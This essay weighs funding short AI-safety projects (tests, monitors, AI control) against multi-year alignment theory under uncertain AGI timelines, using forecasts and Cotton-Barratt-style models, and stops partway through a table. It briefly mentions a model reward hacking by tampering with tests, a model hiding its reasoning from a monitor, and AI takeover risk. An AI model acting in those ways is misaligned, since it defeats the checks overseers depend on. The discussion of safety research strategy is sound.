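# Choosing between near-term and long-term AI alignment work when forecasts fail after a few years

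## The choice, its terms and two reasons plans get shorter

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people ask in the way they mean it. Its funders must decide how much of the work should pay off soon and how much may take many years, without knowing how much time they have. Suppose a funder in December 2026 has enough money for only one of two projects. A team of engineers proposes to spend two years on tests for current AI models and tools that monitor those models in use. A group of mathematicians proposes a seven-year programme in alignment theory, which might show how to build a system whose goals stay fixed while its abilities grow. If AI transforms the world in mid-2030, the mathematicians will be halfway through. If that happens in 2045 instead, the engineers' tools will probably have been out of date for more than a decade, and people may badly want the theory.

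Alignment is hard partly because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a model can score well without doing what they intended. For example, a model whose job is to make a program pass its tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call a reward hack. In a coding assistant, this may waste someone's afternoon. In a system more capable than its overseers, nobody might be able to correct the mistake. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders (the tools that score a model's outputs) to help only for the next few model generations. He gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence,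 meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The two proposals differ in lead time, the number of years between starting a piece of work and its first real effect. Near-term work has a lead time of about three years or less. It includes testing, monitoring, and AI control, which is the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Long-term work would need five or more years of human effort to have a real effect. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) gives agent foundations and decision theory as examples. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals and reason about itself, and decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. Long-term work also includes activities other than research, such as founding a new field or seeing students through their doctorates.

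Three to five years is a grey area between near-term and long-term work, and some research falls on both sides of it. Nesov includes interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, among the work that could be useful soon, but a full account of how a large model reasons might take far longer than three years. A project can also have both early and later effects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the example of direct work on near-term problems, which also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there turns out to be more time.

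Extra money and people cannot shorten serial work much, because its stages must follow one another. In a 2014 essay on when to do work to reduce existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord compared serial work to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Ord was less sure of this consideration than of any other in the essay, because the examples in the business literature lasted a couple of years at most. Still, a funder who triples the mathematicians' budget should not count on seeing the theory in 2029.

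### Lead times and deadlines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord offers some rough markers, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date when such AI arrives. The deadline for a piece of work is the moment after which it can no longer affect how the arrival goes, and it may come before the arrival itself. For example, once a company has settled how it will train a transformative system, a better method that appears a month later may have no effect.

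The basic rule follows directly. Work with a lead time of L years counts only if the deadline falls after L. If V is the good the work would do in time, its expected value at the outset is

V × P(deadline later than L).

Ord applies the rule to the decision of whether to write another book. Planning, selling, writing and publishing the book, then waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

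Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to arrive much sooner than Ord does, so under his forecast the rule discounts plans more heavily. Ord's Forethought essay restates one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term, with a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The engineers would finish in December 2028, a few weeks before the current term ends, so their project would keep about 72% of its value. The mathematicians would finish in December 2033, eleven months into the third of those terms, and their project would keep a little under 37%. On these figures, the theory programme would have to be worth roughly twice as much as the monitoring project, if both were finished in time, to match it. These percentages treat the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline,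 and an earlier deadline would lower both.

The hazard rate is the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year if it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that the deadline has still not arrived after L years is (1 − h)^L. Small differences in h change this chance a good deal over seven years.

| Hazard rate per year | Value the two-year project keeps | Value the seven-year programme keeps | How many times more good the programme must promise |
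|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 64% | 21% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 49% | 8% | 5.9 |

Few people assume a constant rate. Kokotajlo's figures imply about 15% a year for the term that begins in 2029 and about 10% a year for the next one. On that view, if the dangerous period passed without transformative AI, people would have good reason to view slow projects more favorably.

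The rule makes two simplifications. It gives unfinished work no value, which Nesov disputes. It also keeps V the same no matter when the deadline falls, although a year of work may do much more good in one scenario than in another. Leverage is the usual name for how much good a unit of effort does in a scenario, if that scenario occurs. To estimate expected good, a funder needs each scenario's leverage as well as its probability.

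### Poor sight and little time

People often conflate two reasons to prefer plans that finish soon. The first is that a deadline is near. The second is that forecasts become less informative further into the future, so nobody can tell today what will be useful in 2033. Either can hold without the other, but both shorten the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a decision-maker looks when choosing what to do now. Results beyond that horizon may still count when someone judges the decision.

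Ord wrote in 2014 that "we are nearsighted with respect to time." Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. *Broad Timelines* describes what could be different if the transformation comes in 2035. Different companies may lead by then, perhaps because the early leaders failed when a bubble burst. China may make its own advanced chips. The core technology may have changed as much as it did in the nine years before the essay. At the start of that period, there were no large language models and no transformer, the neural-network design they run on.

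Waiting helps a funder who is unsure what work will be needed, but not one who is unsure whether the deadline will come first. Suppose one funder is certain that the deadline is decades away, but sees only a 40% chance that a seven-year programme chosen today will suit the world of 2033. A second funder knows exactly what the world of 2033 will need, but sees only a 40% chance that the deadline holds off until then. Both therefore value the programme at 0.4 × V. Now suppose each keeps the money for five years and then pays for a two-year project. The first funder can choose the project with a much better view of what 2033 requires and has no fear of being late, so it keeps most of its value. The second funder's project finishes when the programme would have finished and faces the same risk from the deadline, so it also keeps only 40% of its value.

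So the two reasons can recommend quite different things. If forecasts are poor but there is plenty of time, somebody still has to prepare for a distant future they can't predict. They might save money, train people who can work on whatever problem appears, or fund several theories in the hope that one fits. With a near deadline, the plan no longer has to cover that future, so savings and half-trained students are worth little and the funder should pay the engineers today.

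*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) treats the two reasons separately. It includes the chance that long-term preparations never become useful in the discount rate, the yearly reduction in the value of later results. Nearsightedness is a separate factor, also distinct from the probability that AI comes soon or late. Five estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared how well people could aim work at AI arriving within 20 years and at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. The ratios ran from 0.5 to 3, with a median of 1.5, and one estimate implied that the later scenario was easier to target. Ord had suggested a far larger effect, calling it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. The two comparisons measure different things and both rest on personal judgement,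 so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

A funder who has no idea when the deadline falls should put some weight on 2028 and some on 2060. Not knowing the date doesn't justify treating the deadline as near.

### Timelines in December 2026

The choice is pressing now because well-informed people's forecasts fall both before and after the date the mathematicians would finish. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50% (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year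 if nobody slows down. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

These forecasts concern different thresholds, so several of them could be right. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, and the mathematicians would be finishing at the end of that period. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, while Erdil's 2040 is the date for automating all work. A funder cannot average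 these dates, but can ask which event would end a given project's chance to help. That event may be different for a monitoring tool than for a theory.

Some of the disagreement remains even when two people forecast the same event. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They tell Patel that they differ mainly on how much AI could speed up AI research with a fixed stock of chips. If each improvement helps the AI find the next one, years of progress might fit into months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for a feedback loop that strong. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will more likely than not have fully automated their research during 2027, and he expects a sharp acceleration after that.

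Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling about every four months. But those tasks were clearly specified and gave plenty of automatic feedback, and Wiblin listed the gap between them and messy real-world work among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress over 18 months.

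### Five answers to the funder

Cotton-Barratt leans towards serving the earliest deadlines first, because only people working now can help if advanced AI arrives early, while many others will have the chance to help if it arrives late. Ord, in the Forethought essay, would also keep funding slow work, because a large enough payoff is still worthwhile when discounted for arriving late. Nesov would start long research that people have no hope of finishing in time, so that AI systems have something sound to continue. In 2014, Ord preferred to build up money, people and influence first and commit to specific research later, for the sake of option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open. The remaining answer is to pick work that holds up in many futures, as Forethought says many strategies do. This keeps regret small, where regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario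 and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded.

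## The case for working on the earliest deadlines first

Nobody who joins the field in 2030 can do anything about a deadline that arrives in 2029. If the deadline arrives in 2045, people now at school will have had years to work on the problem, and they will know far more about the systems they need to make safe. People working today should therefore give early deadlines more of their effort than the probabilities alone would suggest, as Cotton-Barratt argues.

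This argument, usually called the neglectedness argument, depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher spends 2027 on a fairly easy piece of safety work. If the deadline is 2045, somebody else would probably have done the same work by 2030, so the field gets one small result about three years sooner. If the deadline is 2029, the work might not have been done otherwise. An early deadline leaves fewer years for work, and probably fewer people in each of those years, because the field has been growing. Forethought adds that if AI takes longer to arrive, governments and other philanthropists will have more time to notice the danger and raise their spending.

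Early deadlines are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then. The engineers can test their monitoring tools on models similar to the one that will matter. Cotton-Barratt thinks an early deadline may even justify assuming a particular kind of AI, so that researchers solve some cases in time, although a more comprehensive approach might be better with decades to spare. Forethought also expects the risk of an AI takeover to be greater if AI comes early, so there is more risk to reduce.

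*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) presents close to the most extreme version of this position. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows development down, is perhaps early 2028. The post favours work that can produce results within six to twelve months, so even the engineers' two-year project is slow by its standard.

### Why an extra researcher matters less in a crowded field

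Cotton-Barratt's model requires a rule for how quickly returns diminish. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt derives one by assuming that nobody knows a problem's difficulty, even to the nearest power of ten. The difficulty, D, is the total effort needed to solve the problem completely, and any smaller effort solves none of it. As a rough test of this uncertainty, no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30% of the probability for D.

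The simplest way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from x, the least effort that might be enough, to y, the most that might be needed. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and one more unit of effort at that point raises the chance by

1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

For example, suppose an alignment problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year then adds about 0.11 percentage points if the field will put in 100 before the deadline, but only about 0.011 if it will put in 1,000.

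### The model with other people's effort held fixed

Cotton-Barratt compares S, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, with L, in which it arrives during the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either is the probability of facing that case multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, this gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

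Here p is the probability of facing each case. The n terms measure how relevant a unit of work done now will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. The r terms are the total relevant effort, past and future, that each case will have received by its deadline. The r ratio is inverted because more total effort makes an extra unit worth less.

If r is uncertain, the estimate should average 1/r rather than r. Suppose the early case is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average of r is 550, but the average of 1/r is about 1/180, so a real chance of being nearly alone adds a lot to the value of working on the early case. Cotton-Barratt also left out a term for how widely the possible difficulties are spread, but it rarely matters much. Even if one problem's difficulty might span six powers of ten and the other's only three, the answer would change by a factor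 of two.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. The table includes h, which is the work people had already done on each case and is part of a second version of the model.

| Input | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), relative probability | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L), relative relevance of work done now | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
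| r(L)/r(S), relative total effort by the deadline | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S), relative effort so far | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this calculation, extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable, even though that case is less than a quarter as likely by the median estimate.

The figure depends heavily on the estimates used, ranging from 0.12 if the lowest are multiplied together to 153 if the highest are. The group discussed the probabilities before estimating them, but not the other quantities. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might turn a definite preference for early work into an equally definite one for later work.

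### The model in which work attracts more work

The calculation so far assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In practice, a good paper may attract students, and a new field may attract funders. Cotton-Barratt's growth model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that total work on each case grows exponentially and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently.

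With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is near or far. The early case therefore loses the advantage of having a small field at its deadline. What counts is how large a percentage a unit of work adds today, and that depends on how little people have done so far:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)].

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about 50% more valuable. This version omits the term for nearsightedness, and multiplying by its median of 1.5 would bring the result to 0.99, practically a tie. Whether to include the term depends on what draws people in. If a paper attracts students by getting attention, it may not matter much that its ideas are out of date 30 years later.

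Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is between the two versions, and doubts that growth would continue at the same rate up to a distant deadline. Neither case outweighs the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project for one will often be better than a typical project for the other. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should judge work on the later case largely by how much further work it attracts, and only "weakly" recommends more attention to the early case.

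In the 2015 result, "soon" meant any time up to 2035, so both projects could help meet an early deadline, and the result does not settle the choice between the engineers and the mathematicians.

### The same calculation with three years

Suppose instead that "soon" means a deadline before December 2029. The inputs here are illustrative. The chance of an early deadline is 25%, which makes p(S)/p(L) one third, and the median for relevance is still 1.5. For total effort, suppose the field's accumulated work grows by 20% a year and a typical later deadline comes ten years after a typical early one. The field will then have done 1.2^10, or about 6, times as much work by the later deadline as by the early one. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year, so 20% is plausible.

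| What changes | Relative probability | Relative relevance | Relative total effort | Value of early work compared with later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.33 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 10% chance of an early deadline | 0.11 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 35% chance of an early deadline | 0.54 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 65% chance of an early deadline | 1.86 | 1.5 | 6 | 16.7 |
| The later world is easier to plan for | 0.33 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.0 |
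| The later deadline comes only four years after the early one | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The probabilities in the table roughly cover the range of informed opinion. Ord's 80% interval starts three years out, which implies a 10% chance before then. At the high end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their chances for the full three years must be at least as high. But such estimates can change quickly. The biggest single reason for theirs was that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress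 that much by November 2026.

So a low probability can make the two cases equal, but within this range of opinion it does not clearly reverse the answer. Lead time can reduce the advantage of early-deadline work more. The formula counts every early deadline, but a two-year project cannot help with one that falls before it finishes. If the 25% is spread evenly over 36 months, the engineers will finish in time for only a third of it, about 8%. That alone reduces the starting result from 3.0 to 1.0. A six-month project would reduce it only to 2.5.

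The mathematicians have the same problem, since they can't help with any later deadline that falls before December 2033. If half of the later probability falls before then, the engineers are ahead again by two to one. The engineers' tools might also stay useful for a while after 2029, which the calculation ignores. Still, the funder would do well to ask the engineers for a simple working monitor by the summer of 2027 and leave refinements until later.

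Past effort is the input most likely to reverse the growth model's answer. The 2015 estimates assume three times as much past work on the later case as on the early one. If researchers have now done twice as much on the early case as on the later one, h(L)/h(S) is 0.5, and the result is 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.17. Work on the later case would then be six times as valuable.

It is therefore unclear whether early deadlines are still neglected. Cotton-Barratt saw reasons why people might work on them too much or too little. People like problems that are close and concrete, but they hate looking silly, and someone who prepares for a 1% chance will usually seem to have wasted the effort. On balance, Cotton-Barratt expected too little work on early deadlines. That is less of a worry now that some forecasters think an early deadline is more likely than not. But Jurkovic still thinks most non-technical people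 in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to produce benefits within a year.

### Five hundred people and two deadlines

Dividing researchers evenly between an early and a late deadline can leave the early one with less total work. Suppose only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and transformative AI will arrive in exactly 10 or 20 years, with equal probability. If a planner puts 250 people on each deadline and the early date passes without transformative AI, all 500 will spend the next decade on the later deadline. The early deadline will have received 2,500 person-years of work and the later one 7,500. To give each 5,000, the planner has to put everyone on the early deadline for the first ten years.

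Equal totals are a sensible aim here if returns are logarithmic. Let p be the probability of the early deadline and x the person-years spent on it. The planner wants to maximise

p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(10,000 − x).

The best number of person-years to spend on the early deadline, x, is 10,000p, where p is the probability of that deadline, up to the 5,000 person-years available in the first decade. Within that limit, the early deadline's share of total effort should equal its probability. If p is 50%, everyone works on the early deadline first. If p is 25%, half of them do, and if p is 10%, a fifth do.

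The case is stronger if the field is growing. If 1,000 people will be available in the second decade, the best x rises to 15,000p, and the best plan assigns everyone to the early deadline for the first ten years if its probability is at least one in three. A planner who believes AI will probably come late may therefore still have nobody preparing for late AI during those years.

The example fits a research group better than a foundation, because a foundation can save money for the 2030s but researchers can't save their working hours. A foundation with a fixed sum, logarithmic returns and even odds between the two deadlines would spend half on the early one and keep the rest for the later one.

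### Planning for a world like today's

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method called nearcasting for planning around early deadlines. It involves trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, in which pollsters estimate who would win an election if it were held today. This is easier than predicting who will win the actual election.

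In Karnofsky's nearcast, the leaders of an imaginary company called Magma have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of what the models do. It can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without expecting a less careful rival to get there first. With these details fixed, a planner can ask what Magma should test, how it should use the delay and what it would wish somebody had prepared.

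A funder could use the same method on the engineers' proposal, asking which of today's companies would install the monitor and whether it would still work if the model hid its reasoning. The mathematicians' proposal is much harder to question in this way, because nobody can describe the system their theory would apply to.

People can also learn something from nearcasting by repeating it every year or two, seeing which recommendations still hold, and correcting their habits of thought. Karnofsky doesn't claim much for this feedback, and expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

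Nearcasting assumes that the world has hardly changed when transformative AI is a year away, which implies that the change must then come very fast. Karnofsky considered this a key way in which reality would probably differ from the scenario. A nearcast made in December 2026 would need a different starting point, since METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Nearcasting makes work more relevant if the deadline is early, but somewhat less useful if it is late.

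### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt admits that the assumption of logarithmic returns does "quite a bit of work" in the 2015 models. Under that assumption, a field ten times as large makes an extra unit of effort a tenth as valuable, and the median inputs give a result of 3.3. With the same inputs, if the chance of success grew with the square root of effort, the extra unit would be about a third as valuable and the result would fall to 1.04. If every unit of effort helped equally, the size of the field would not matter and the result would be 0.33, which favours later work. If returns diminished faster than logarithmically, so that the extra unit was worth a hundredth as much, the result would be 33.

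The earlier essay gives examples of problems for which the rule fails. One combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of effort. Suppose alignment is like that, and the early case will receive 400 units in total while the later case receives 4,000. One more unit then does nothing for the early case, because the neglect that seemed to make early work valuable also keeps the field from finishing the chore in time. The rule would also fail if a slow but certain method required 100,000 units, because an extra unit would then be worth a great deal to a well-funded field that had almost reached that total.

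The rule also doesn't entirely fit the work it is meant to support. Cotton-Barratt derived it for one-off questions of unknown difficulty, and contrasted these with engineering jobs that repeat a known task many times. The mathematicians' programme looks like a one-off question, but much of the engineers' work, such as writing tests for known failures, looks more like a repeated task, and its returns might be closer to proportional for a while.

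In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the reasoning from a single problem to fields that contain many separate problems, which is probably a better description of safety engineering. If the engineers deal with the most dangerous failures first, their later tests will be worth less even if each takes the same time to write. But this gives no reason to expect returns to diminish at exactly the logarithmic rate.

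### Early deadlines that nobody can meet

Under the formula, an extra unit of effort is most valuable where there is least effort, but it may achieve almost nothing before some early deadlines. If a company is a few months from transformative AI and expects a careless rival to follow within weeks, an outside research group will struggle to change what happens. In the starting case above, early work was worth three times as much as later work. That advantage disappears if a unit of effort is less than a third as effective before an early deadline as before a late one.

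Money is especially likely to run into this limit. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. It expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich by then but unable to spend most of its resources well, because new projects take time to grow and new researchers take time to train. Forethought therefore favours the earliest deadlines more clearly for experienced people who can start work immediately than for funders. The funder in our example has engineers ready to begin, but it may find it much harder to hire a second team as good, and harder still to hire a tenth.

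Jurkovic thinks the shortage of time calls for a different kind of work. He recommends that non-technical people persuade AI companies to slow down or pause, lobby California's government for a law or executive order, and lobby in Washington if a sufficiently serious incident occurs. Technical researchers could develop the measurements of AI progress and research automation that a pause would depend on, or investigate incidents for evidence of danger. Jurkovic would still have some people work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or substantial slowdown, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their human researchers.

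Much of this isn't alignment research, so a strong belief in early deadlines is not automatically a reason to do near-term alignment work. A successful pause would also postpone the deadline, which would give the engineers time to finish and improve the mathematicians' chances.

### Work that cannot wait

People often argue that if there is little time, the urgent work has to happen now, and if there turns out to be plenty, people can do the slow work afterwards. Switching from urgent to slow work is also supposedly easier than switching the other way. This argument assumes that starting the slow work late does little harm.

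Suppose the funder can pay for both projects, one after the other, and the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year. If the engineers go first, the mathematicians start two years late and their programme loses 19% of its expected value. If the mathematicians go first, the engineers start seven years late and their project loses 52%. The theory programme should therefore go first only if its expected good is at least about 4.6 times that of the monitoring project. When the funder could afford only one, a factor of 1.7 was enough to favour the theory programme. So there is a strong case for starting short projects early, because they don't delay the others for long.

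The claim is weaker if the slow work has to wait for a whole series of short projects. In the example with 500 people, the later deadline might require a theory that takes 12 years of successive steps. If everyone spends the first decade on the early deadline, only ten years remain, and the theory will be two years late however many people work on it. The planner could avoid this by assigning ten people to the theory from the start, leaving 98% of the staff for the early deadline.

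Work other than research has this problem too. Forethought argues that postponing preparations for a late deadline sometimes has drawbacks, and its examples of slow strategies include building a strong AI safety community in China and supporting junior politicians. Cotton-Barratt also preferred separate efforts for early and late AI to ignoring one of them. A funder who accepts the argument for early deadlines should therefore find out whether anyone else is paying for the theory before giving all the money to the engineers. If nobody is, a small grant for the opening stage of the mathematicians' work could keep their seven-year project on schedule.

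## The case for also funding work that takes five years or more

A small grant would keep the mathematicians on schedule for a year or two, but somebody would still have to pay for the rest of the seven years. Ord thinks such projects are often worth the money. In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, that people are very unlikely to find out long before it does, and that slow work therefore keeps much of its value.

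The argument starts from disagreement among experts. Anyone who is confident of one date has to think that equally well-informed people who favor other dates are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but in a dispute between equals, the other side sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence. Ord would therefore spread the probability over many years, and he thinks averaging several experts' forecasts is a reasonable approach.

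Averaging forecasts limits how much any one confident forecast can lower the expected value of slow work. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 5%. A funder who trusts only the first would expect a five-year project to keep 20% of its value. Weighting both equally raises that to 57.5%, and giving the second expert only a quarter of the weight raises it to about 39%.

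Many individual forecasts are broad too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

But a broad distribution can still put much of its probability on early dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so a project finishing in 2031 would have kept less than half its value. A funder also has reason to trust some experts' forecasts more than others. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This is a reason to give early dates somewhat more weight, though 18 months is a short test for forecasts about the 2030s.

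Ord also warns against using the uncertainty to pick a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt.

### The book at other odds

Ord's five-year book keeps 80% of its value because Ord gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before the book is finished. Other people would put that chance much higher. The table compares the book with a project that does half as much good but has its effect immediately.

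| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | Value of the book compared with the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 times as much |
| 50% | 50% | The same |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4 times as much |

The slow project is therefore the worse choice once the chance of early arrival passes 50%. But few quick projects produce results immediately, and arrival could also come before they finish. With a constant hazard rate, the break-even chance of arrival within five years is 58% if the quick project takes one year and 69% if it takes two.

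Neglect, however, favors the quick project, and Ord accepts that in some cases it matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect makes the quick project 1.5 times as valuable, that project goes from half as good as the book to three-quarters as good. It is then the better choice if the chance of early arrival is more than 25%, which is not far above Ord's own estimate.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years, it would still be their best option about half the time after taking all this into account. The guess depends on how much better that option is than the next one, and Ord thinks it is not unusual for it to be several times better. On Ord's timelines, even a ten-year project keeps slightly more than half its value, so leaving neglect aside, an option twice as good as the quick alternative should still be the better choice.

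If our funder uses Ord's forecast and spreads the probability evenly between the dates Ord gives, the engineers' project keeps about 91% of its value and the mathematicians' programme about 69%. The theory would have to do only about 1.3 times as much good as the monitoring tools to make up the difference, compared with roughly twice as much on Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term.

### Slow projects and the portfolio

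Ord's list of slow work includes founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD and making a major career change. It also includes rising through a large organisation or government, and training promising students in AI safety or governance. Most of these are worth less than faster options if only the next three years count. Over a longer period, some of them can grow by attracting other people.

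Ord's examples come from personal experience. As a graduate student, Ord planned to give away much of his career income, then founded Giving What We Can with Will MacAskill in 2009 to help others do the same. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members. Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance when Ord met him ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because AGI seemed too close.

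These examples are all successes, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail. They do show how large the gains can be, and how someone can lose them by overestimating the chance of an early deadline. They are less useful for judging the mathematicians' proposal, because a movement can do some good in its second year, while an unfinished theory might do none.

Ord mainly criticizes how the field as a whole divides its effort. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk prepare for it a great deal, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting that AI will come early. Ord isn't sure, because it's hard to see everything the field is doing. Ord's evidence is that calls for work on very short timelines are much more common than calls for work on long ones.

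Planning for early AI can also do damage if AI comes later. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without the events in Kokotajlo's scenario, even though its writers meant it as an illustration. Somebody who thinks the world has only two years may compromise with whichever companies and politicians are powerful now, and have the wrong allies in 2035.

This doesn't require each person to divide their time between preparing for early and late AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord preferred people to specialise, as long as the field as a whole covers a range of dates. He rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. For example, starting a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of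 all if AI were ten years away.

### What avoiding a takeover is worth

Forethought's January 2026 note drops the assumption that finished work is worth the same whenever AI arrives. It compares the leverage of work in scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

They separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be if people avoided one. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, for example from preventing a coup that uses AI, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. In Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, they add the two together:

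gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding a takeover without and with the extra work. K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding values of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and the future would then be worth 0.2. Raising the chance by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, while raising the value by 0.01 gains 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Safety work is therefore worth less if the future it saves is likely to go badly for other reasons.

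Mia and Will estimate K₀ by multiplying four probabilities. Each row assumes that AI has not taken over and the rows above it went well. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Good-enough values are ones that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. The last row covers failures such as people fixing their values too early or being unable to bargain with those who hold different values.

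| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good-enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
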